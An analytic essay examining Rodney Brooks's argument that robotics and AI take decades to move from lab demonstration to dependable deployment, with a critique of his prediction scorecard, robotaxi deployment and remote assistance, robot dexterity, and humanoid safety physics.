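# Rodney Brooks on the long gap between lab demonstrations and dependable deployment

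## What Brooks claims and how he keeps score

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who has worked in artificial intelligence since 1976. He argues that people underestimate, often by decades, how long a new technology takes to get from a lab demonstration to dependable deployment. In a lab demonstration, a system does a task under conditions its makers choose. In dependable deployment, paying customers use it regularly in ordinary conditions, without the makers stepping in to fix each failure. Deployment at scale means use in numbers large enough to matter to a city, an industry or a country. It takes longer still, and many technologies that looked good in the lab never reach it. To test his view in public, Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he reviews them every year.

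Brooks ran MIT's AI laboratory and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, for the decade to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, in 1990. Brooks wrote in a review published in July, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), that iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Rethink Robotics, which he started in 2008, delivered thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body to factories between 2012 and 2018. His current company, Robust.AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

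Brooks therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, since the makers of humanoid robots, whose promises he attacks hardest, also want to sell to warehouses. Robust.AI reprinted his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (2026) on its company blog. In the July review, Brooks writes that the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's self-driving company, need help from remote staff, while his own robots have no remote operators and "just work." His commercial interest is a reason to care who scores his forecasts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

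### The claim and its versions

Brooks set out an early version of this argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), an essay on seven habits of thought that cause bad forecasts. The seventh is misjudging the speed of deployment. Web companies can release new code almost hourly, because another copy costs next to nothing and they can quickly withdraw a bad version. Hardware is expensive to replace, so owners keep it for a long time. Brooks had seen factory PCs still running Windows 3.0, a 1990 release. Even new factories run on programmable logic controllers, a 1968 invention that engineers still program as though it were a network of electrical relays. One big manufacturer of the equipment told him it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. He concluded that new ideas in robotics and AI take "decades, not years" to spread. In 1987, for example,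 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway, and Brooks guessed that real deployment of self-driving vehicles might come four, five or six decades after that.

Slow replacement of old equipment explains delays only after there is something to buy, so it does not explain why the 1987 van was still not a product in 2017. Brooks has another explanation for that. In an interview quoted in FlowingData's *iRobot founder with a practical view of AI and robotics* (2025), he told the journalist Om Malik that people underestimate the "long tail" of the natural environment, meaning the endless supply of rare situations that never come up in a demonstration.

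In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), Brooks added a rule for judging how ready an idea is. If nobody has demonstrated it in a lab, it is a "long, long way off", even if the physics allows it. If there are only prototypes, it is still a long way off. If versions already operate at scale and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may come fairly soon, provided anyone wants it. Electric cars, for example, can use brakes, windscreen wipers and manufacturing expertise developed over a century. The hyperloop, a scheme to shoot passenger capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, had almost no existing technology to build on. Brooks listed what its builders would have to invent, including life support inside the capsule and a way to reach one stuck a hundred miles from a station, and predicted no regular service before 2050. The companies formed to build it have since shut down. The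 rule worked well in this case, but it doesn't specify how many years an idea will take.

In an interview with the writer Martin Ford from around 2018, Brooks said the rule at Rethink was that if no lab demonstration existed 30 years ago, it is too early to think of making a practical product now. The rule is meant for a company deciding what to build, and it covers the time from a lab demonstration to a product a customer could buy, which comes well before deployment at scale.

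*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, is the latest version of Brooks's argument. He says a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid lab demonstration, by which he means one that works repeatedly, and some ideas take much longer. Hype moves far faster. San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, but a year later almost all the AI advertisements he could find on them were for agents. Going from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale, as it did with domestic electrification and container shipping. Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing these time scales. They see improvements arrive every six months or so after a research breakthrough and assume that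 businesses will change at the same pace.

It is hard to get a single measurement from Brooks's accounts. In the 2017 essay, the gap in driving starts with the 1987 freeway run. Talking to Malik in 2025, Brooks counted from the 2007 driverless-vehicle contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and got "almost 20 years". The Rethink rule gives 30 years from lab demonstration to practical product. The 2026 scheme times one period that ends at the solid lab demonstration and another that starts at the engineered product, but gives no length for the period between them, which is the one the Rethink rule measures. Anyone checking the claim has to pick the end points first, and for driving that choice alone changes the answer by two decades. The gap for hardware is on the order of decades throughout.

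In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (April 2025), Brooks gives one completed example from his own research. At a robotics conference in St Louis in March 1985, he presented a way for a robot to map its surroundings as it moves. A robot that tracks its own position makes small errors that add up and distort the map, a problem called drift. If the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can measure how far off its estimate is and correct its positions for the whole trip. This step, loop closing, is the basis of what engineers now call SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, from Toulouse, presented the same idea at the same conference. They had run experiments with sonar, while Brooks proposed using vision and had no experiments. Both approaches had poor geometry for the correction, and in 1986 Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman published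 a treatment that made the idea "practical-ish", in Brooks's word.

Hundreds of people then worked on it for twenty years, but early this century the visual version still wasn't practical. Demand from deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind recent AI, later made graphics chips cheap enough to make it practical. Robust.AI's robots now rely on the technique.

Thirty years is about right for that case, though the starting date is uncertain because Brooks had an idea in 1985 but no demonstration. It is harder to draw a general rule from how the gap ended, because the last obstacle disappeared when an industry working on something else made its chips cheap, and a gap that depends on outside developments like that has no fixed length.

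The gap might also be shorter next time. In a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), Brooks called the present a golden age for robot deployments and listed parts that other industries had made cheap: cameras and motion sensors from phones, motors and batteries from electric scooters, and $3 processors from household appliances. He also listed SLAM itself as mature. If waiting for parts filled much of the old thirty years, a robot that needs only those parts ought to arrive sooner. A reader made a similar argument in a comment on the August 2026 post, suggesting that the cycles were shrinking to perhaps ten years. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in every one of his examples. That is a fair warning about wishful thinking, but he did not compare recent gaps with older ones, which is the only way to settle whether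 the gap is shrinking.

### How the scoring works

Brooks put dates on his forecasts because, he complained in 2018, pundits make wild predictions and bear no responsibility for being right or wrong. He later explained, in a passage quoted in Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence*, that he also meant the dates to curb inflated expectations.

Brooks uses three labels for his predictions. NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before 2028. BY 2028 means it will have happened by then. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, when he will be 95. A NET and a BY together make a window. For example, he expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available NET 2030 and BY 2040.

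For a few machines, Brooks dated the lab demonstration and the product separately. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, he gave NET 2026 for a lab demonstration, NET 2030 for an expensive product and NET 2035 for an affordable one. For a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, he gave 2023 for the lab and 2025 for deployment, reasoning that smart speakers already provided a platform. These gaps of two to nine years seem inconsistent with his 30-year Rethink rule. NET dates are only lower bounds, so they allow a short gap without committing him to one. Under the Rethink rule, though, a home robot that no lab would show before 2026 would not become a product until 2056 or later, and he would have had to label it NIML.

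Each January Brooks reviews the tables and colour-codes the dates that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In the 2025 review he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened much sooner than he predicted but fall short of what everyone had been promising. One of his examples is Waymo's reliance on remote staff. Another is flying cars, a phrase that used to mean cars that could also fly but that companies now use for electric helicopters without wheels.

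In July 2026, Brooks settled seven predictions six or eighteen months ahead of their dates. He counted six "no earlier than" forecasts as accurate and one "by" forecast as missed. He left 19 predictions open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". The early rulings seem safe enough. For instance, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

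### What a good score is worth

A NET forecast fails only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as accurate even if the event never happens. The seven predictions Brooks settled in July include a 2018 forecast that private companies would be flying customers on suborbital trips more than once a week, NET 2022 and BY 2026. Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024, and Blue Origin announced a two-year pause in January 2026. Because nobody has come near the weekly rate, the NET half of the forecast counts as accurate and the BY half as too optimistic. Of the 43 entries in the three tables of 2018, only nine have a BY date, and three of those concern the mood of academics and the press.

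Brooks predicted that a robot able to carry a parcel the last ten yards, from the vehicle to a spot inside the front door, would be demonstrated in a lab no earlier than 2025 and deployed no earlier than 2028. As of July 2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. In 2019 a carmaker and a humanoid-robot company made a film of a robot getting out of a van and delivering a package, but Brooks classes it as "humanoid robot theater", his name for one kind of staged demonstration that suggests more ability than the system has.

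Both dates are therefore accurate. They would also be accurate if a lab first demonstrated the robot in 2045, or if nobody ever did. A forecaster who thought in 2018 that the robot was ten years away could have agreed with this entry, and so could one who thought it was impossible. The entry also can't be used to measure the gap between demonstration and product, because the demonstration hasn't happened.

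Readers made the general complaint when they discussed his 2025 review on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in the thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). A reader called rexreed observed that a forecast of flying cars in widespread use NET 2025 would still be true if they arrived in 2060, and wanted narrow windows instead. Another, Denzel, answered that Brooks was countering executives who had promised such things much sooner. That is the best defence of the NET dates, because an earliest date is informative when serious people expect the event sooner, as plenty did with self-driving cars in 2018. The defence is weaker for the delivery robot, because Brooks recalls that the idea "was in the air" but cites no forecast that his own contradicted.

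A third commenter, qznc, told Brooks to use a third-party platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket if he wanted a credible scorecard. On such a site, each question has written terms for settling it, and someone other than the forecaster applies them. Metaculus forecasters also state probabilities. Brooks does not, so nobody can check whether the predictions he is nearly sure of come true more often than his hunches. An outside judge would matter most when people dispute whether a predicted event has happened. A NET forecast can fail only if the event comes early, and when it seems to have, Brooks decides both what happened and what everyone had meant by the words.

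In his favour, anybody can mark the list again. The 2018 post is still online, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) Brooks writes that he has never changed the original columns of the tables, only the comments beside them. (The copies do differ in one place. The first driverless taxi service in a major US city has NET 2022 in the 2018 post and NET 2021 in the tables of 2026. It looks like a slip, and his verdict would be the same for either year, but a platform would have locked the date.)

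In January 2026 Brooks judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, which is strange because his list consists mostly of "no earlier than" (NET) dates that, by his own marking, have held. His judgement makes sense only if he privately treats the NET dates as rough estimates of when things will happen. In that case, lateness does count against him, and the list is a much better test of whether he has the pace right.

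Brooks's predictions will be harder to score from now on. He is dropping the long tables from his annual review and will revisit the old predictions as their dates arrive, alongside five newer ones that cover the decade to 2036 and have no intermediate dates. One of the five is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands, but he doesn't say what would count as pathetic. The prediction about self-driving cars does have a measure, the rate at which people have to intervene, because he expects that rate to determine whether the taxi companies can make money.

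## Self-driving cars

Engineers first demonstrated a vehicle driving itself on a public freeway almost forty years ago, and the public has been able to buy rides in driverless cars for about six years. Driving is the best documented of Brooks's cases, and also the one where people can most easily disagree about whether what he forecast has already happened.

### From Munich to fifteen metropolitan areas

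In 1987 Dickmanns's van drove 20 kilometres near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour while the people aboard kept their hands off the controls. In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that did about 98% of the steering while they worked the throttle and brake. They called the trip No Hands Across America. In 2007 DARPA held its Urban Challenge, in which cars with nobody inside had to obey traffic rules among other vehicles on the streets of a disused air base. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Brooks thinks this was when people began to see such cars as practical. In 2012 he rode in a Google prototype that took him onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office, and in late 2017 Waymo began running empty cars on public roads in Phoenix.

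By then car and technology executives were promising much more. Brooks keeps a list of twenty of their forecasts from about 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025 and, by his count, none had come true, even late. He chose and scored the forecasts himself, so the list can't establish how accurate executives were in general, but missing all eighteen is still a very poor record. He also notes that the goal changed. People originally imagined a family car that its owner could send anywhere without a driver, but "self-driving car" now usually means a taxi.

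General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major American city, San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and the company was not entirely open about the accident. GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024.

Waymo took over the lead. At the start of 2025 it served San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and during the year it added Austin and Atlanta. In January 2026 Brooks gave it a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year. It exceeded that, serving 14 cities in early September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 metropolitan areas in October, with about a dozen more cities in preparation (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Its fleet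 grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, and Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

California makes robotaxi companies report their operations, so the best figures come from there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides for September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year before. But on 19 May 2026, after several safety incidents, Waymo took its cars off freeways, where Dickmanns had started 39 years earlier. It began to put them back only at the end of July.

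Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs vehicles with no steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In July 2026 Brooks described Zoox's San Francisco service as larger than before but "still not really available to the public".

Tesla has moved faster than Brooks expected. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with ten or twelve cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by 20 August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without those employees. By December the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on the 10th. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed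 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis.

It is harder to establish how well Tesla's robotaxis drive. Tesla says they have covered 10 million autonomous miles, but it hasn't said how many of those miles had a supervisor aboard. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports the company's July claim, but Tesla decides which incidents are notable. Still, Brooks's forecast that only Waymo and Zoox will matter in the United States, one of his five for the decade to 2036, looks doubtful after one year.

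### Measuring the gap

The length of the gap depends on which events in this history mark its start and end. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. By the end of 2024 it had a San Francisco service that, to Brooks, looked and felt like an ordinary taxi service. The last column of the table uses 2032, the earliest date Brooks considers possible for a taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points that meets his standard.

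| Starting point | Years to Phoenix, 2020 | Years to San Francisco, 2024 | Years to Brooks's standard, 2032 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich freeway run, 1987 | 33 | 37 | 45 or more |
| No Hands Across America, 1995 | 25 | 29 | 37 or more |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 13 | 17 | 25 or more |
| Brooks's ride in the Google car, 2012 | 8 | 12 | 20 or more |
| Empty cars in Phoenix, 2017 | 3 | 7 | 15 or more |

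So the gap ranges from three years to more than 45, depending on which demonstration is paired with which product. In a fair comparison, both do the same job. The 1987 van stayed on a freeway with people aboard. Its nearest commercial equivalent is hands-free motorway driving with a driver watching, which General Motors began selling as Super Cruise in 2017. That gap is thirty years, which matches Brooks's rule at Rethink. A robotaxi has to handle junctions and other traffic with nobody at the wheel, which was first shown publicly at the Urban Challenge. Paid rides followed 13 to 17 years later.

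The second gap could be shorter still, because the Urban Challenge was one event on one day, and Brooks requires repeated success for a solid demonstration. Measured from the Google car of 2012, the gap is 8 to 12 years. These gaps support his general claim that products come a decade or so after demonstrations, but not the thirty-year rule. The later gap is also shorter. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they favor the view of the reader who told Brooks that the cycles were shrinking.

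None of these dates marks deployment at scale. Brooks points out that Waymo's fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone.

### The people behind the car

Brooks lists three groups of workers who support Waymo's driverless cars. Customer agents talk to passengers through the car. Remote assistants look at images from the car's cameras and tell it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left because it can't turn right. The third group is gig workers, who use an app called Honk and earn around $20 for a small job such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Tow-truck operators use the same app to find cars with worse problems.

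Brooks thinks he saw a Waymo receive remote assistance in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside his house, on a steep and narrow San Francisco street, when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He walked at the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more, where a human driver would have understood at once that the truck was staying put. After a long pause, the car turned partway round, stopped for a few seconds and drove off uphill. Brooks infers that a remote worker had picked a spot on the road for the car to move to, and that the car's own software then planned the rest.

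On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut that began late in the morning spread across much of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Drivers there must treat a junction with dark signals as if every entrance had a stop sign. According to a statement Waymo published three days later, which Brooks quotes at length, its cars follow that rule by design but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the cars left waiting added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

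Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and would now send the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks calls the checks a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars.

The failure can be understood as a staffing problem. A remote centre can serve a large fleet cheaply as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. In the summer of 2026, Waymo's cars made about 1,760 stops a day for remote assistance across California. If a quarter of those 7,000 crossings had produced a request, one city's cars would have matched that daily total within hours, and with a smaller fleet. Waymo hasn't said what the real share was. Brooks worries about an earthquake, which could also knock out the mobile network that the gig workers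 depend on.

### Interventions and profit

A robotaxi company saves money by not paying drivers, but each human intervention adds back some of the labor cost, which is why Brooks is interested in the intervention rate. In January 2026 he wrote that the companies don't advertise the rate but that it was "believed to be every few miles of driving".

The regulator's data for Waymo in California show far less frequent remote assistance than Brooks estimates. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or about four for every hundred rides. The figure counts stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving, and it doesn't cover the gig workers. Brooks's estimate is closer to the *New York Times* report in November 2023 that Cruise staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles.

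The difference matters greatly for the business. Suppose each stop takes three minutes of a worker's time and the worker costs $40 an hour, so each stop costs $2. Waymo's California cars drive about eight miles per ride, including empty miles. At one stop every 206 miles, remote help costs about 8 cents a ride. At one stop every three miles, it would cost more than $5, a large share of the fare for a short ride. The wage and the three minutes are made-up figures, and a company also has to pay people to be on standby for the next power cut. Even so, at the rate California reports, remote advice is probably not what keeps Waymo from making a profit.

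Empty driving looks like a bigger problem. Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may be growing faster than demand, or that Waymo is positioning cars for new territory, but the data aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

### Is an assisted car driverless?

Brooks's most contested prediction is that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would arrive in a major US city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He still counts the forecast as open, partly because people assist the cars.

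Brooks argues that remote assistance falls short of Level 4, the grade of automation in which a car needs no human driver to take over within set places and conditions. SAE International's J3016, the standard that defines the levels, doesn't support him. Its 2021 revision separates remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which that person gives information or advice and the car still does all the driving. In one of its examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unexpected roadworks and receives a new path from a remote worker. A Level 4 system must be able to stop safely without help, but it may have help to continue the trip. Waymo's remote assistants, as Brooks describes them, are therefore compatible with Level 4.

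SAE added that definition three years after Brooks made his forecasts, so he can fairly say it wasn't what people had in mind in 2018. He can also say that Level 4 is a weak standard, because a car that stops at an unlit traffic light and waits for advice may meet it while blocking the junction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument to Brooks's after the 2023 report about Cruise. He argued that cars needing help every few miles were nowhere near what the company had led the public to believe. That was a strong objection to Cruise, but it is much weaker against a car that stops for help every 206 miles.

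Brooks's own rulings are harder to defend, because he has used two standards. In July 2026 he settled his forecast that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He wrote that he had meant "really driverless" cars but would now let remotely assisted ones qualify, because the world had changed. He was sure the forecast would hold either way. If he applied the same rule to the NET 2032 entry, remote staff would no longer be a reason to keep it open. A sceptic could fairly say that he relaxes his definition only when doing so is unlikely to prove a forecast wrong.

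The same problem affects his first taxi prediction, that a limited service would start in a major city no earlier than 2022 (2021 in some copies). Waymo's 2020 service came before either date. Brooks could reply that it ran in the suburbs, but in 2024 he denied that the event had happened for a different reason. Cruise had admitted to human help, he said, and one had to assume the same of Waymo.

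Brooks has two better reasons to leave the 2032 entry open. First, the forecast is for arbitrary pick-up and drop-off, and Waymo still chooses where to stop. One night in August 2026 it left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support. Second, he wrote in his 2018 post that the milestones are about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations, and that the true test is whether the owners make money. Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year at the start of 2026 and raised $5 billion of debt that October, but neither figure shows whether it makes a profit. Brooks wrote that test down in advance, so it is much fairer than a definition of "driverless" that he applies to some entries and not others.

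Brooks's 50-city ruling is probably right but less safe than he thinks. He assumed that Waymo would end 2026 with ten cities and so would have to quintuple in a year. From 15 it would have to slightly more than triple, and the dozen cities in preparation would bring it only to 27. But the forecast counts cities, not metropolitan areas. Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, all suburbs of Phoenix, are among the hundred largest cities in the country. Counting such suburbs separately would bring the total to 50 much sooner.

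Passengers and other road users may care more about whether the cars hit people than about whether they are called "driverless". Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The human figures exclude freeways and come from police records, which Waymo adjusts to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the any-injury figure, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

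A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the study found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did slightly worse than people.

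These results are good, but they are for the cars and their remote staff together, and don't measure how the cars would do alone. They also don't measure traffic jams. A car that waits at a dark signal for permission to move counts as crash-free, even if a fire engine is stuck behind it.

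## Robot hands, home robots and humanoids

Unlike a self-driving car, which has to avoid touching things, a robot that folds laundry or helps someone out of bed has to touch them with the right force. Brooks thinks this is so hard that nobody has yet given a solid lab demonstration of most of the robots he made forecasts about.

Rodney Brooks forecast dexterous robot hands, which can grasp and manipulate all sorts of objects, for the 2030s. In January 2026 he wrote that hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly and that machine learning hadn't sped up their improvement.

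By then he had also seen no lab demonstration of a home robot that could handle clutter and even a single step. Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum robot navigate houses well but cannot handle steps. In July Brooks added that his 2030 and 2035 dates for products were "in real danger".

Brooks also predicted that no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He marked this forecast accurate in July. A few labs have shown a robot doing one such task, but Brooks has seen no demonstration of even one that "works again and again". He had assumed that research funders would respond to ageing populations, and they didn't. If he is right about that, the delay is partly due to a lack of money and is weaker evidence that the engineering is hard.

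### How Brooks recognises a staged demonstration

Humanoids that dance and somersault do it on hard floors, and Brooks says that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) has tuned each move to that exact floor and those walls. A towel on the ground that a small child would walk over could make the robot fail. The "homes" in company films have wide, clear walkways and no people, and the robots' hands usually pick things up with a painfully slow pinch. Companies publish videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but Brooks says that when they show this to a live audience, a person is always teleoperating the robot, or directly controlling its movements.

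A staged demonstration can still show what a robot's hardware can do. In July 2026 the robot maker 1X showed new hands for NEO, its home humanoid, picking grapes and screwing in a light bulb. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, reports that each hand, with its wrist, can move in 25 independent ways, compared with 27 for a human hand, and has sensors that can detect when a grape is slipping. The article also cites *Wired*'s report that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or were controlling them remotely. The video is therefore poor evidence that NEO can do these tasks alone, but better evidence that the hand can do them with a person in charge. This suggests that control is now a bigger obstacle than hardware for such tasks. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, likewise concluded that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

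### Why touch matters

In September 2025 Brooks explained in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* why he expects humanoid companies' current approach to fail. The companies are selling a machine that can take over a person's job without any change to the workplace, so it needs hands about as good as a person's. They hope to achieve that dexterity with end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns from a huge number of examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Figure, a Californian humanoid company, announced that it would train its robots on first-person video of people doing things. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up.

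End-to-end learning has worked extremely well for speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the problem. Speech software typically cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each one into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out what a listener needs to hear. Image software uses a network structured to recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Language models take in text as common pieces of words, and writing was already a way to store and send language. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so nobody knows what touch data to give a network.

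A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles and takes four times as long.

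Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching their robots the wrong thing. The robots learn a policy, a rule for choosing each action directly from what the robot senses at that moment. People often seem to follow a plan instead, using touch to adjust it as they go.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Oliver, a reader who works on robot manipulation, pointed out in a comment that the woman had relied on touch all her life and still needed only about 20 extra seconds to find a way without it. He expected practice to close the gap. His group has robot hands that manipulate objects for long periods without sensing, because the soft material adapts to the object. He still agreed with Brooks about humanoids. Brooks gave a better example in reply to another reader: people can reach into a bag pocket they can't see into, tell the objects apart by touch and pull out the right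 one.

Another commenter compared touch with language. Sceptics used to say that a machine couldn't master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never experienced. Brooks admits in the essay that the success of language models surprised him for this reason. So the argument that a machine can't learn something because it lacks the relevant sense has already failed once. But the same commenter noted that language models had the internet to learn from, and there is no comparable data on handling objects.

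### The "bitter lesson"

A well-known source of the case for simply using more data and computation is a short post from March 2019 by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that the "bitter lesson" of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit more computation keep beating those that build in human knowledge.

Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved to designing the networks and preparing the training data. He thought some failures came from building in too little human knowledge. One image system read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. His remaining objections were about the resources these systems use. For example, the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500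 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

The cost objections show that learning is expensive, but not that it doesn't work. The design objections are better, but Sutton could accept most of them. Building in the idea that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture is a much smaller intervention than writing rules for what a cat looks like.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about robot hands than they seem to. Sutton's lesson is about how to learn from data, while Brooks's complaint is that the data leave something out. More computation can't recover a force that the camera never captured, but it might recover one that shows up indirectly, such as in how far a cushion dents. A robot with touch sensors could learn the rest by practising. They disagree about how much of the missing information these two methods can supply.

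Many people in robotics think Brooks is wrong. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes Chris Paxton, a robot-learning researcher, who wrote that he didn't agree with Brooks's essay, but the quotation doesn't include his reasons. Other researchers told the newspaper that they could add touch sensors or use data from inside robots that people operate remotely. Brooks would probably welcome the sensors, since he praises an MIT project in which a person works while wearing a robot hand attached to a glove, and the hand's touch sensors collect data.

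The best evidence against Brooks so far comes from Figure. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports the company's September results from 30 homes that were new to its robots, a much harder test than a film set. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

However, the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Benjie Holson, a Robust.AI colleague of Brooks quoted in the essay, had already explained why towels suit this kind of training: a robot can fold one with a simple pinch, little force and a precision of one to three centimetres. Figure's result is good evidence that data from people help a robot cope with new places, but it doesn't show whether a robot can learn from such data to find keys in a pocket. It also doesn't contradict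 the home-robot forecast, which is about getting around a house with steps and allowed for a lab demonstration in 2026.

Figure's 56% success rate is also far too low for a product. In his September 2025 talk, Brooks said that robot technologies need at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine (99.99% and so on). A 99.9% success rate means one failure in a thousand attempts, while Figure's rate means 440.

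### Why he keeps three metres away

Today's two-legged robots use powerful motors to keep their balance. When a robot starts to tip, the motors pump energy into the legs, which release it by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, the legs still have that energy and can hit a bystander hard. When a reader asked why the robot couldn't just cut its motors, Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving, "like an axe falling on you".

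Brooks argues that the many people who have felt safe standing next to a half-size humanoid have learned little about how safe a full-size one is. If every length grows by a factor *s*, volume and therefore mass grow by *s*³. Since force equals mass times acceleration, he says, the same acceleration takes *s*³ times as much energy. A robot 50% taller needs 1.5³ = 3.375 times as much, and one twice as tall needs 2³ = 8 times as much.

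That step treats force as if it were energy. Energy is force multiplied by distance, and the distances also grow in a bigger robot. His factor of eight is right for limbs moving at the same speed, but the energy of a fall grows as *s*⁴, so the essay understates the problem. A robot that is 90 centimetres tall and weighs 10 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 10 × 9.8 × 0.45 = 44 joules when it falls flat. If every length doubles, the robot weighs 80 kilograms, its centre of mass is 90 centimetres up, and the fall releases about 706 joules, 16 times as much.

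Brooks's January scorecard overstates how quickly the danger from a falling humanoid grows with its size. He writes that the danger is "roughly cubicly proportional to the weight of the robot", but he presumably meant height. Weight already grows with the cube of height, so his wording would make a robot twice as tall 512 times as dangerous. The error matters because several companies are now making lighter humanoids. Halving a robot's weight only halves the energy of a fall from the same height, but his wording implies that it cuts the danger to an eighth. Brooks also points out that a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person.

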